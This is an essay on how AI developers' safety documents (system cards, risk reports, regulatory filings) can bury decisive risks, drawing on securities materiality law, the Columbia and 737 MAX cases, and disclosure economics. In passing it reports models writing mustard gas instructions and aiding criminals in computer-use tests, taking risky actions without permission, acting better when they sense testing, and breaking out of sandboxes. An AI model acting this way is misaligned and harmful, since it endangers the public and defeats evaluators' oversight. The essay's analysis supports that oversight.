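# Disclosure formats for AI safety documentation submitted to auditors and regulators

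## The documents, their readers and their length

Disclosure formats for AI safety documentation are the forms in which AI developers tell outsiders what they know about the dangers of their models. A format specifies what goes into a document, in what order, at what length and for whom. Formats matter because outsiders act on these documents and often have little else to go on. A reviewer is anyone who must judge a developer's safety documents, such as a regulator's official, an independent auditor or a government testing institute. Reviewers can seldom repeat all of the developer's tests, so they work largely from what the developer wrote. The documents have also grown fast. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published a safety report of 122 pages in 2025 and one of 319 pages in 2026. A reviewer has to find any risk that ought to stop a release, wherever it appears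 in the report.

### What developers write, and for whom

A framework is a developer's standing document on how it assesses and limits severe risks, written before any particular model exists. In Europe its contents follow a voluntary Code of Practice, which providers of general-purpose AI can use to meet their duties under the EU AI Act. The Code's text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to set out tiers of risk, the criteria for judging a risk acceptable, the safeguards for each tier and the points at which they will run extra tests. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. Signatories notify the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models, of their framework. The Office's officials must decide whether following the framework would catch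 a dangerous model in time.

A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model on its capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Google and Meta call theirs model cards. Customers, journalists, researchers and officials all use the card, and most of them want to know whether to believe the developer's claim that the model is fit for release. Readers who want to check a result need the evaluation appendix, the part of a file that gives the methods, results and samples of individual tests. Developers do not always keep that part separate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives the test methods in its chapters, and its "Appendix" holds only interview results on the model's welfare and a blocklist for one benchmark.

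Two further documents go to European authorities. The AI Act requires providers to keep technical documentation on a model or system and to show it to authorities, who use it to check compliance. The Code's signatories give the AI Office a safety and security report, called the Model Report, for each model with systemic risk. The Act uses that term for risk tied to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The AI Office has to judge from the report whether the developer was right to call the remaining risk acceptable. California and Illinois require frontier developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a model. Its readers are the public and state officials, who can hold the developer to what it published.

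An outside auditor writes the audit report after examining the developer's records. The report states whether the developer followed its framework, or whether the evidence supports its claims, so that a regulator or company board can decide how far to rely on the developer's word. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, compares and grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index found that company frameworks sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits", which suggests that such reports are still too rare.

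Developers also write papers that fit none of these names. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the company's system cards with each release, risk reports every three to six months, and standalone reports on model behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is more than 80 pages long and argues in eight numbered claims that catastrophe from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) is unlikely. Later system cards record how the new model changes this argument without repeating it. This saves regular readers a lot of reading, but someone who reads only the card sees the changes without the original argument.

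### Three reading tasks

Anyone deciding whether a model may be deployed needs to know the worst it can do, what the safeguards prevent and what danger remains. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic judged that the model could help with known chemical and biological weapons but did not cross its threshold for novel ones. It said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models, and added that the version without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A reviewer could base most of a deployment review on those few sentences. The Future of Life Institute reports one such decision by a government, saying that the US Commerce Department ordered Fable 5 suspended within days of its June 2026 release, citing national security. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page records that access was later restored.

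A reader cannot tell from the card alone whether a developer kept its own rules. The reader also needs the version of the framework that applied at the time, and evidence from outside. For example, Anthropic's framework sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the speed of the company's own research. Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, had not reached that threshold. The commentator thezvi disputes this in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had just estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times and possibly as much as 3, and he points to a 95% interval of 1.62 to 2.28, which includes 2.

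METR's estimate concerned a later internal model, so it does not refute Anthropic outright. But the threshold covers acceleration that the company observes or expects. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledged in its filing for a public share sale, the day after the release, that it had met the threshold because of what it expects from future models. A reader needs the framework, the card, METR's report and a securities filing to follow the question this far. The framework also changes over time, and the contents list of Anthropic's August risk report includes an updated threshold for this same risk.

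Comparing developers requires the same facts about each company, stated in the same terms. For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute had seven outside experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using model cards as part of the evidence. The cards left gaps on matters such as external testing and whistleblower protection, so the institute also sent the companies a survey, which five of the nine answered. Comparisons can mislead even when companies report scores under the same benchmark name. On its page for Fable 5.2, Anthropic lists its score on the cybersecurity test CyScenarioBench beside OpenAI's, but notes that each company's scores come from different tasks.

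A layout that suits one of these tasks may do little for the others. The deployment reviewer wants the worst finding on the first page, the person checking the rules wants exact wording and dates, and the person comparing companies would rather have fields that every developer fills in the same way than either of those.

### How long the files are

The Future of Life Institute counted the pages of the early 2025 cards for a comparison of seven developers. The page counts for later Claude models come from dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025), *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) and *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026), all three on personal sites, and from thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The figures for Opus 4.7, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3 are second-hand and slightly less reliable. The figure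 for Sonnet 4.5 is the page number on which its final numbered section ends.

| Card | Year | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 2025 | 14.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 2025 | 17 |
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | 2025 | 31.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 2025 | 122 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 2025 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 2025 | 147 |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | 2025 | 26 |
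| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 2025 | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 2026 | 212 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 2026 | 232 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 2026 | 244 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 2026 | 319 |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 2026 | 77 |

Length also varies widely between companies. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 is about four times as long as OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 and twelve times as long as Google's for Gemini 3. Whether the longer card informs its reader better is disputed.

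Card length also understates the total documentation, by different amounts for different companies. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, Google published a separate 45-page paper on whether models can evade oversight alongside its 17-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic published a 25-page report on safeguards alongside its 122-page card. For GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, OpenAI published a short safety overview that refers readers to the full card. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is available as a web page, so a page count means little.

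The contents list of the Fable 5 card gives the starting page of every section, so readers can work out how many of its 319 pages each section takes up.

| Part of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changelog, executive summary, contents | 11 | 3% |
| Introduction | 3 | 1% |
| Evaluations under the framework (weapons, AI research, alignment risk) | 42 | 13% |
| Cyber | 12 | 4% |
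| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | 6% |
| Agentic safety | 11 | 3% |
| Alignment assessment | 119 | 37% |
| Model welfare | 34 | 11% |
| Capabilities | 56 | 18% |
| Appendix | 13 | 4% |

The chapters on the framework's thresholds and on cyberattack total 54 pages, slightly fewer than the chapter of capability scores. The alignment assessment, which tests how the model behaves when it could deceive or do damage, is more than twice as long as those two chapters combined. About 36 of its pages deal with whether its tests can be trusted, for instance whether the model notices that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. Anthropic's conclusion on alignment risk is in the framework chapter, on pages 52 to 56, but much of the evidence for it is in the alignment assessment, which begins on page 98.

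Most of the growth in length since 2025 has been outside the chapters on severe risk. The Future of Life Institute counted 36 pages of frontier risk evaluations, including cyber, and 29 pages of alignment assessment in the Opus 4 card. The comparable sections of the card published thirteen months later had 54 and 119 pages. Alignment assessment accounts for 90 of the 197 pages added between the two cards.

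A page count also applies only to a particular version, since developers revise cards after publication. On June 25, 2026, sixteen days after the Fable 5 card came out, Anthropic corrected the level of alignment risk in the executive summary from "low" to "very low" to match the chapter it summarizes. OpenAI revised the alignment section of the Astra card six days after publishing it and expanded the passage on the limits of its tests. OpenAI notes in the change log that readers should not take an absence of observed failures as proof of reliability.

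### The people who have to read them

The cards for Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 appeared between February and June 2026 and total 1,007 pages. At three minutes a page, which is quick for technical prose with charts, one person would need about 50 hours to read them once, without checking anything or reading any other company's documents. Anthropic then published at least three more cards between the start of September and early November. Even thezvi, who publicly reviews each new Claude card, wrote that one has to skip things in the 319-page Fable 5 card, and he passed over whatever had changed little since the previous cards.

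Some official and independent reviewers can test a model as well as read its documentation. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model before release, as did METR and Frontier Design. Running their own tests is reviewers' best protection against badly arranged documentation, but it takes up the time of the same small pool of specialists who would otherwise be reading that documentation.

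The AI Office has the broadest formal task of the reviewers. In 2025 the independent experts who had chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter called for a dramatic increase in its staff, to 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 in the full team implementing the AI Act. Their statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the chapter, does not give the unit's size at the time, so it does not show how large the shortfall was. The chairs described the existing staff as exceptional but few in number and occupied by urgent deadlines, with nobody assigned to watch the frontier of AI development. They also asked for faster hiring and higher pay for technical experts, on the model of the UK institute.

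The chairs drafted the chapter on the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under the systemic-risk duties. They warned that the Act's presumption of systemic risk, which applies to models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, might cover hundreds of models within a few years unless the Commission adjusted it. The 100 staff could probably read every file from fifteen companies closely, including the long cards. If they had hundreds of models to review, they probably could not, and what the Office noticed would depend largely on how the files were arranged.

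### Late and thin reports

A reviewer can also receive too little documentation, or receive it too late. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. On April 9, Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported that none had yet appeared. They noted that Google had promised at the White House in 2023 to publish such reports for major new models, and had made similar pledges to the G7 and at a summit in Seoul. A spokesperson told them that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". According to the Future of Life Institute, Google's position was that the release was a preview and that a detailed technical report would come once per model family. But people were already using the model, and a report that arrives after launch cannot inform the decision to launch.

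When Google eventually published the card, 2 of its 17 pages covered safety evaluations, 8 covered frontier risks and half a page covered external tests. Other companies' disclosures that spring were also late or incomplete. Nolan and Kahn noted that OpenAI published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks after releasing the tool. Meta's card for Llama 4 covered frontier risks in one page and, according to the Future of Life Institute, included no quantitative results on biological or cyber risks. The institute found no card for xAI's Grok 3, and nothing on safety evaluations in the 22-page technical report for DeepSeek R1.

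Since then, Anthropic has published its long cards on the day of release, as it did with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8, and California and Illinois now require frontier developers by law to produce a report at deployment. The record is mixed among the companies that disclosed least in 2025. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute moved Meta up from sixth to fourth and credited it with a more detailed framework. It moved xAI down from fourth to seventh and criticised "gaping holes" in its evaluations, including the lack of any data on AI research capabilities. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek still had no published framework, so reviewers have no company rules to check them against.

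## When a risk is decisive and how it gets buried

A risk is decisive if knowing about it could change a reviewer's decision to accept, restrict or stop a model. Severe or likely risks may not be decisive. A reviewer who already knows of a severe risk and has demanded safeguards will decide the same way after reading about it again. Language models sometimes invent citations, but a regulator would be unlikely to stop a release for that. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, includes case studies of the model switching language unexpectedly and taking part in junk science. Both findings are embarrassing, but a reviewer would probably reach the same decision without them.

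A dull fact can reveal a decisive risk. Suppose a developer notes in one line that it tested an early version of the model for weapons capabilities and then retrained the model. A whole chapter of test results may no longer apply, and a reviewer might hold the release until the developer repeats the tests.

Whether a risk is decisive also depends on the decision the reviewer has to make. A fault that appears only when a model operates a computer could justify restricting a computer-use product, but would hardly matter for a chatbot that only handles text.

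The word "could" in the definition needs a limit, since almost any fact could change somebody's mind. American securities law has dealt with the same problem through the concept of materiality.

### Materiality

In securities law, a material fact is one so important that a company may not misstate it, or omit it where the omission would mislead. The usual test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC Industries, and its nominees held five of the ten seats on TSC's board. The board then proposed to sell all of TSC's assets to National in exchange for National's securities. The two companies recommended the deal to TSC's shareholders in a joint proxy statement, the document that asks shareholders for their votes. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued over what the statement left out, including that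 National's president chaired TSC's board.

An appeals court had sided with Northway on several of the omissions, reasoning that material facts include everything a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court found this bar too low. It held that an omitted fact is material only if there is "a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important" when voting. It is enough that the fact would have carried real weight in the shareholder's deliberations or significantly altered the "total mix" of available information, even if nobody can prove it would have changed the vote. The Court repeated this test in 1988 in *Basic v. Levinson*, as the law firm Perkins Coie notes in *The Loneliness of Making the Materiality Decision* (2021).

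The Court worried that a low bar for disclosure, with heavy liability for leaving out anything that might matter, could lead managers to protect themselves by choosing to "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". It gave no examples to support this prediction, but the incentive is clear, since an omission could lead to a lawsuit and an extra page costs almost nothing. An AI developer that fears criticism for leaving something out of a system card has the same incentive.

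By this standard, a risk "could change the decision" if there is a substantial likelihood that a competent reviewer would give it real weight in deciding whether to accept, restrict or stop the model. Unlike a shareholder voting yes or no, a reviewer can attach conditions to an approval, so details of where and how a model fails will matter more often. The Court also held that doubts about whether a fact is important should be resolved in favor of the people the rule protects, partly because management controls what the statement contains. A developer has the same control over its safety file.

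The test still leaves plenty of room for argument. TSC's shareholders received part of their payment in warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. The proxy statement gave the warrants' market price as $5.25, but an investment bank advising on the deal had valued them at about $3.50. With the bank's figure, the apparent premium for holders of TSC's common stock fell from 22% to 2%. The appeals court treated this as bad news the companies had omitted. The companies replied that the premium was 14% even with the lower figure, based on share prices in early October, when they set the terms. The Supreme Court left the question for trial. A developer and a reviewer may also disagree in good faith about whether a finding is decisive, unless the developer has set a numerical limit in advance.

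### How a reviewer comes to miss a decisive risk

A developer can keep a decisive risk from a reviewer in at least six ways, which differ in how much a careful reader could still learn about the risk.

| Failure | What the developer does | What a careful reader could still find |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves the risk out of the file | Nothing, except perhaps a gap where a result should be |
| Vague wording | Reports the risk in words that conceal its size or meaning | A reason to ask for the figure |
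| Remote placement | Reports it clearly, but far from the argument for release | The whole finding, given time to reach the page |
| Scattering | Divides it among several documents or chapters | All the pieces, but the danger only after joining them |
| Dilution by averages | Merges it into a total made up mostly of easier cases | The bad result, if the developer also published a breakdown |
| Flooding | Submits more than anyone can get through in the time | Everything in principle, but only a sample in practice |

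Burying a decisive risk means disclosing it in a way that a competent reviewer is likely to miss. Vague wording, remote placement, scattering and dilution are forms of burying. Omission is different because the developer does not disclose the risk at all. Flooding affects the whole file and makes every form of burying more effective.

A risk is buried if a competent reviewer is likely to miss it, so a developer can bury one by accident. The Supreme Court likewise defined materiality without reference to motive, and left open how culpable a company must be before it is liable. Intent still matters for penalties and for how far a reviewer should trust the rest of a file.

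When a test result is missing, it matters a lot whether the developer withheld it. A reviewer can ask a developer that never ran the test to run it, but one that ran the test and withheld the result has given the reviewer a reason to doubt everything else. Intent matters much less with vague wording, since a writer may be vague out of uncertainty, and the reviewer should ask for the number in either case. Remote placement is weak evidence of intent because many developers report their tests chapter by chapter. Scattering often comes from revising old documents. Averages are normal practice and become suspicious mainly when a developer has calculated a breakdown and published only the overall figure. The company in the Supreme Court's hypothetical example of flooding was trying to protect itself from lawsuits and may have had nothing to hide.

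### The foam slide

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, after a piece of insulating foam struck its wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers assessed the damage and briefed NASA officials with slides from Boeing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reproduces one of the slides with comments by Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information.

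The engineers titled the slide "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". An official in a hurry would read this as good news about the shuttle's heat-shield tiles. According to Tufte, however, "conservatism" referred to the choice of models for predicting damage, not to the predicted damage. On the slide's bottom line, the engineers recorded that the foam's volume was 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the tests. They were therefore relying on a model calibrated with pieces 640 times smaller than the one that hit the shuttle. (Later analysis reduced the factor to 400.) Tufte suggested the title "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" instead.

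The officials had to decide whether possible wing damage needed further investigation before the shuttle returned. A model used so far outside its data could not show that the wing was safe, so anyone who understood the bottom line had a good reason to ask for more evidence. By the test above, the risk was decisive. The officials were satisfied that Columbia was not in danger, and nobody investigated further.

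Vague wording did much to obscure the risk. The engineers used "significant" or "significantly" five times, and Tufte found that the meaning ranged from barely detectable to fatal. Just above the two volumes, they wrote only that the flight condition was "significantly outside of test database". The volumes were also badly placed, although the slide had just 11 short sentences and a reader could still have found both numbers and divided one by the other. The Board blamed careless language and the habit of condensing engineering analysis onto slides. Its discussion of the slide does not suggest that anyone meant to conceal the problem.

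A clearer slide might not have saved the crew. The Board said the leader of the mission's management meetings rushed to a preconceived conclusion that there was no safety issue, and managers had already refused the engineers' request for images of the damage. Some managers told the Board they could not have done anything anyway. The management team also heard only a three-minute version of the original 40-minute briefing, so information that was unclear in the first meeting may well have been absent from the second.

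The Board also found something close to flooding at NASA. The agency's list of critical items tracked 5,396 hazards, of which 4,222 could each destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of those, and more than 36% of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. The heat protection system was on the list, where anyone could have looked it up, but one entry among thousands did little to draw attention to it.

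### The scattered description of MCAS

MCAS is software on the Boeing 737 MAX that can move the tail stabilizer to push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. It activated on both flights that crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then asked a team from its own staff, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions to examine how the FAA had approved the flight controls. The team, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

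The team concluded that the FAA "was not completely unaware of MCAS", but the agency had received information about the system in fragments, which went to separate groups of staff. Many of Boeing's certification documents were revisions of those for the previous 737, and several of them each held part of the description of how MCAS worked and connected to other systems. The team thought this scattering had affected the outcome. It believed that if the FAA's technical staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have required an issue paper, a formal document for settling how a manufacturer must show that a design meets the rules. The paper would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots use to raise or lower the nose. The team also believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. The team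 already knew about the crashes, so hindsight probably had some influence on these judgments. Even so, they describe a decisive risk, because the missing knowledge would have changed what the regulator did.

A better index would have solved the problem of scattered information, but even a diligent official could not have assembled the full picture, because Boeing had left some information out of its submissions. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds but did not update the certification plans or some of the safety documents. The team concluded that FAA staff could not have learned from the documents how much authority MCAS had over the aircraft or which signals it used. The FAA received a summary of the hazard assessment late in the process, while the detailed analysis and important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal papers.

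The volume of paper made matters worse. Certification produced many long documents, and the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 people, 24 of them engineers. The Boeing unit that did certification work on the agency's behalf had about 1,500.

The reviewers traced the scattering to the rule that lets a manufacturer certify a changed aircraft by amending an earlier approval, rather than to a plan. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* suggests a harsher view of Boeing's motives in a section headed "A Plan to Downplay MCAS". A regulator can act without settling that dispute. For example, the FAA could follow a recommendation in the reviewers' compilation and refuse any description of a function that is fragmented among several documents.

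### Three findings in the Claude Opus 4.6 card

Critics have complained that Anthropic gave too little prominence to a finding about computer use in its 212-page system card for Opus 4.6. In Anthropic's pilot tests, the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet*, the model wrote detailed instructions for making mustard gas and kept accounts for a criminal gang. Such behavior was rare or absent in text-only conversations. Anthropic wrote that its standard alignment training was "likely less effective" when the model used a graphical interface.

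The contents list places the pilot tests on page 113. In the abstract on page 3 and again in the introduction on page 9, Anthropic mentions computer use, but in connection with a different fault, "overly agentic behavior", in which the model takes risky actions without asking permission. Neither passage mentions that the model helped with crimes when it was operating a computer, so someone who reads only those pages will associate computer use with the wrong problem. The contents list also has sections on malicious computer use on page 83 and overly agentic behavior on page 103, so a reviewer of a computer-use product has at least three places to check.

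Anthropic stated in the abstract that none of the increases in misaligned behavior had "affected our deployment assessment", and in the introduction it called the model's overall safety profile very good. On February 10, days after the card came out, Anthropic disclosed the computer-use finding again in a separate report on sabotage risk, and that disclosure made headlines. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) quoted Anthropic's statement that the model had knowingly supported work toward chemical weapons "in small ways". The longer quotation in NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 showed risky behaviors when optimizing narrow goals* shows that the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, had the same weakness.

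That last fact strengthens Anthropic's case for releasing Opus 4.6, because refusing the release would have left users with an older model that had the same fault. It does much less to support releasing computer use without restrictions, because the finding suggests that safety training in conversation does not fully carry over to that product. A reviewer who can impose conditions would want to see the finding in the abstract, so for that reviewer this is a case of remote placement. The headlines are not evidence that the finding was decisive, since mustard gas in a spreadsheet would attract coverage whether or not it affected the decision.

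The card reports a related finding in a later part that begins on page 148. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal signals that it was being tested, the model became modestly more willing to assist with misuse. The company acknowledged that Opus 4.6 might therefore take part in harmful misuse more often in real use than its tests suggested. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes this passage and agrees with Anthropic that the effect was not yet distorting the results much. In the abstract, the company lists awareness of being tested among the subjects it investigated but doesn't give the result. Each finding is fairly modest alone, but together they mean that the model assisted with crimes in computer-use tests and that tests of misuse may understate the problem, so a reviewer would benefit from reading the two parts together.

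A third finding has a stronger claim to be decisive, though its coverage was less colorful. On page 13, Anthropic explains that it could no longer use benchmarks to easily rule out the need for its next level of protection, ASL-4, for AI research risks, because Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the threshold scores. It therefore relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of its employees. thezvi objected that the company was proceeding "on the basis of vibes". The finding is hardly buried, since it is stated plainly and fairly near the front, but the abstract mentions only that Anthropic deployed the model under the existing level, ASL-3, not the weaker basis for that choice. To avoid resting its compliance on such a difficult judgment, Anthropic prepared the sabotage report to the ASL-4 standard.

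In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic replaced the short abstract of earlier cards with an executive summary that begins with the evaluations under the company's framework for severe risks.

### Model M: an invented filing

Real cases involve disputes about what people knew and meant, so an invented one is useful for testing the categories. Suppose a developer submits a 300-page card for Model M. On page 3, the card reports that the model refused 98% of 4,000 harmful prompts on average. On page 214, it reports that experts got past the safeguards in 12 of 50 attempts (24%). The developer's own limit for such failures is 10%.

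The experts succeeded in 12 of 50 attempts, or 24%, more than twice the 10% limit. The sample is small, but bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because a true rate of exactly 10% would produce 12 or more successes only about three times in a thousand. The developer set the limit in advance, so it cannot easily argue that the excess is unimportant. The risk is decisive unless the developer has since repaired the safeguards and tested them again, in which case the new result should appear next to the old one.

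This case is dilution by averages only if the 50 expert attempts are among the 4,000 prompts. If they are separate, the 98% accurately measures how the model responds to a broad set of prompts rather than to expert attempts. The failure is then remote placement, made worse by a reassuring number at the front. Combining the two sets would also hide the experts' results. The model failed to refuse 80 of the 4,000 prompts, and adding the experts' 12 successes makes 92 failures in 4,050 attempts, for a refusal rate of 97.7%, which still rounds to 98%.

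Small changes to the filing would put it in another category. It would be an example of scattering if the developer stated the 10% limit only in its framework, because the reviewer would need both documents to see the breach. If page 214 said that the safeguards "showed some weaknesses under expert pressure", the wording would be vague. Whether 300 pages amount to flooding depends on the deadline. At the three minutes a page assumed earlier, a reviewer starting at the beginning would reach page 214 after nearly eleven hours. A team with a month could easily do that, but one official with two days and several other files might not get that far.

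The developer may object that it did not hide the result, because it published the exact figures and anyone could search the file for "expert" or use the contents list. It may add that every finding has to go on some page, and that after an accident critics can always say the important one was buried. The objection has some force. Disclosure on page 214 is much better than omission, because outsiders can find the result later and hold the developer to it. Journalists found the computer-use results for Opus 4.6 this way.

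A reviewer has to decide by a certain date and cannot use a fact that surfaces afterwards. NASA's officials had the two foam volumes in front of them, and parts of the FAA knew about MCAS. In *TSC*, the Supreme Court also considered where facts appeared. It found the missing job titles less important because the proxy statement "prominently displayed" National's 34% stake. Both companies had told the securities regulator in other filings that National might count as TSC's parent, but the Court still treated leaving this out of the proxy statement as an omission. It declined to call that omission material as a matter of law, though not on the ground that shareholders could have looked up the filings.

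The worry about hindsight is harder to dismiss, and an accusation of burying should rest only on what the developer knew when it filed. The accusation against Model M's developer meets that standard, because the developer knew its limit and knew that the experts had exceeded it, yet it put the 98% on page 3 and the 24% more than 200 pages later.

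## Why more pages can leave a reviewer less informed

When reading takes time, a reviewer may learn less from a file that reveals everything than from a shorter one. The developer of Model M could defend its filing by pointing out that it published every figure, and a well-known argument in economics seems to support that defense. According to the argument, a company that wants to be trusted will reveal everything it knows, even if no law requires it, and its readers will end up fully informed. But this conclusion depends on the assumption that reading takes no time.

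### The full-disclosure argument

Economists usually credit the argument to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, though *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) also cites versions from 1978 and 1980. Suppose ten developers have models with safety scores from 1 (worst) to 10 (best), one at each score. Each can publish its score or say nothing, but none can lie. If all ten stayed silent, a reader would guess the average, 5.5, for each. The developers with 6 or more would do better by publishing. Once they do, only those with scores from 1 to 5 are still silent, so the reader's guess for them drops to 3, and the developers with 4 and 5 publish. The guess drops to 2 and then to 1.5, and the developers with 3 and 2 publish in turn. Only the developer with a score of 1 has no reason to publish, and the reader can infer its score anyway. Economists call this process unraveling.

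The same reasoning applies to sales talk. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model has a lower lifetime cost. A buyer who follows this reasoning would wonder which charts the salesman didn't show.

The argument needs at least five premises, and they fare differently when the thing disclosed is an AI safety file.

| Premise | Why the argument needs it | Does it hold for an AI safety file? |
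|---|---|---|
| The sender knows its own result | Otherwise silence may only mean that nobody ran the test | Not always, since developers skip tests |
| The sender cannot lie | Otherwise a developer with a 1 would claim a 10 | Roughly, where a false statement can bring penalties |
| Publishing costs nothing | Otherwise a middling developer may stay silent to save the cost | Roughly, except for details that would help an attacker |
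| The reader knows that the sender wants a high guess | Otherwise the reader has no reason to treat silence as bad news | Yes |
| The reader takes in whatever the sender publishes | Otherwise publishing a bad result can have the same effect as hiding it | Not when the file is long |

When a result is missing, readers cannot always assume the worst, because the developer may have skipped the test. The missing data on AI research in xAI's evaluations could mean that the company got a bad result or that it never tested for one. Long files create a different problem. Unraveling works because readers can see when a developer is silent and mark it down for that. A developer that reports a failure on page 214 has not been silent, so readers have no omission to penalize, but a reviewer who never reaches that page will judge the model as if the failure did not exist.

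The same logic could apply to length, but a 319-page card is weak evidence that its developer has something to hide. In theory, a developer with good results could state them briefly, so a long file should count as bad news, and every developer except the worst would then write a short one. Jin and colleagues show that the theory predicts this when long reports leave readers unsure enough of the truth. However, AI developers also have honest reasons to write a lot. They run more tests as models become more capable, and they share the fear of blame for omissions that, as Harvard Magazine (2019) notes, gives listed companies a reason to include even the tiniest details. A reviewer who penalized length would probably penalize the most open developers first.

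Jin and colleagues describe a model by Perez-Richet and Prady (2012) in which senders face a certifier, such as a bond rating agency, that must understand their documents before vouching for them. Even senders with good news may add complexity, because the certifier may respond by lowering its standard for approval. An outside auditor of an AI developer is in much the same position as that certifier.

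### How far a reviewer gets in 20 hours

Suppose a reviewer has 20 hours and spends five minutes on each page, rather than the three assumed earlier, to leave time to check a few things. The reviewer will get through 240 pages. If a single decisive page is equally likely to be anywhere in the file, the reviewer has an 80% chance of reading it when the file has 300 pages and an 8% chance when it has 3,000, even though the developer of the longer file has removed nothing and said nothing false.

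The chance of seeing a risk drops much more steeply when the information about it is scattered across pages. If the reviewer must read two particular pages to see the risk, making the file ten times as long cuts the chance by a factor of a hundred, from about 64% in the short file to 0.6% in the long one.

An index changes the numbers a lot. Suppose it points the reviewer to one 60-page chapter, and that chapter is the right one 70% of the time. The reviewer reads it in five hours and spends the other fifteen on 180 pages picked at random from the rest.

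| Situation | 300-page file | 3,000-page file |
|---|---|---|
| One decisive page, no guidance | 80% | 8% |
| Two pages needed together, no guidance | 64% | 0.6% |
| One decisive page, index right 70% of the time | 92.5% | 72% |

With this index, the long file is only moderately worse than the short one. But longer files tend to have longer chapters. If the chapter in the long file had 600 pages, the reviewer could read only 240 of them, and the chance would fall to 28%.

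Searching a file takes longer as the file grows. If a term appears once every five pages and each hit takes half a minute to check, the search takes half an hour in a 300-page file and five hours in a 3,000-page file. The reviewer must also think of the right word, and a search for "failure" or "limit" will miss a result that the developer described vaguely.

An experienced reviewer can often guess where to look for problems without reading the whole file. But a developer that wants to hide something can learn where reviewers seldom look and put the bad page there. Reading some pages at random is a partial defense. The chance of finding the bad page this way is small in a long file, but the developer can lower it only by adding more pages, not by moving the bad one.

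A reviewer can find a page without it affecting their judgment. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, tested whether a risk that a language model can find in a company's documents also affects the model's judgment of the company. They kept the facts about the company the same and varied only the unrelated text around them, from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model could still retrieve the risk when asked about it directly, but the risk's influence on its investment judgments shrank until it was indistinguishable from noise. People may do better than the model, though the foam slide suggests they can fail in much the same way.

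### A laboratory test of complex reports

Jin and colleagues tested the theory on 294 people aged 25 or under at a Harvard Business School laboratory. In each round, a computer drew a secret number from 1 to 10 and showed it to one member of a pair, the sender. The sender could not lie about the number, but could make the report more complicated by choosing how many numbers it contained, from 1 to 20. The computer generated these so that they added up to the secret number. The other player, the receiver, then had 60 seconds to guess the secret number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more for high ones, and everyone knew this. Each person played 30 rounds, some as sender and some as receiver, and learned the secret number after every round.

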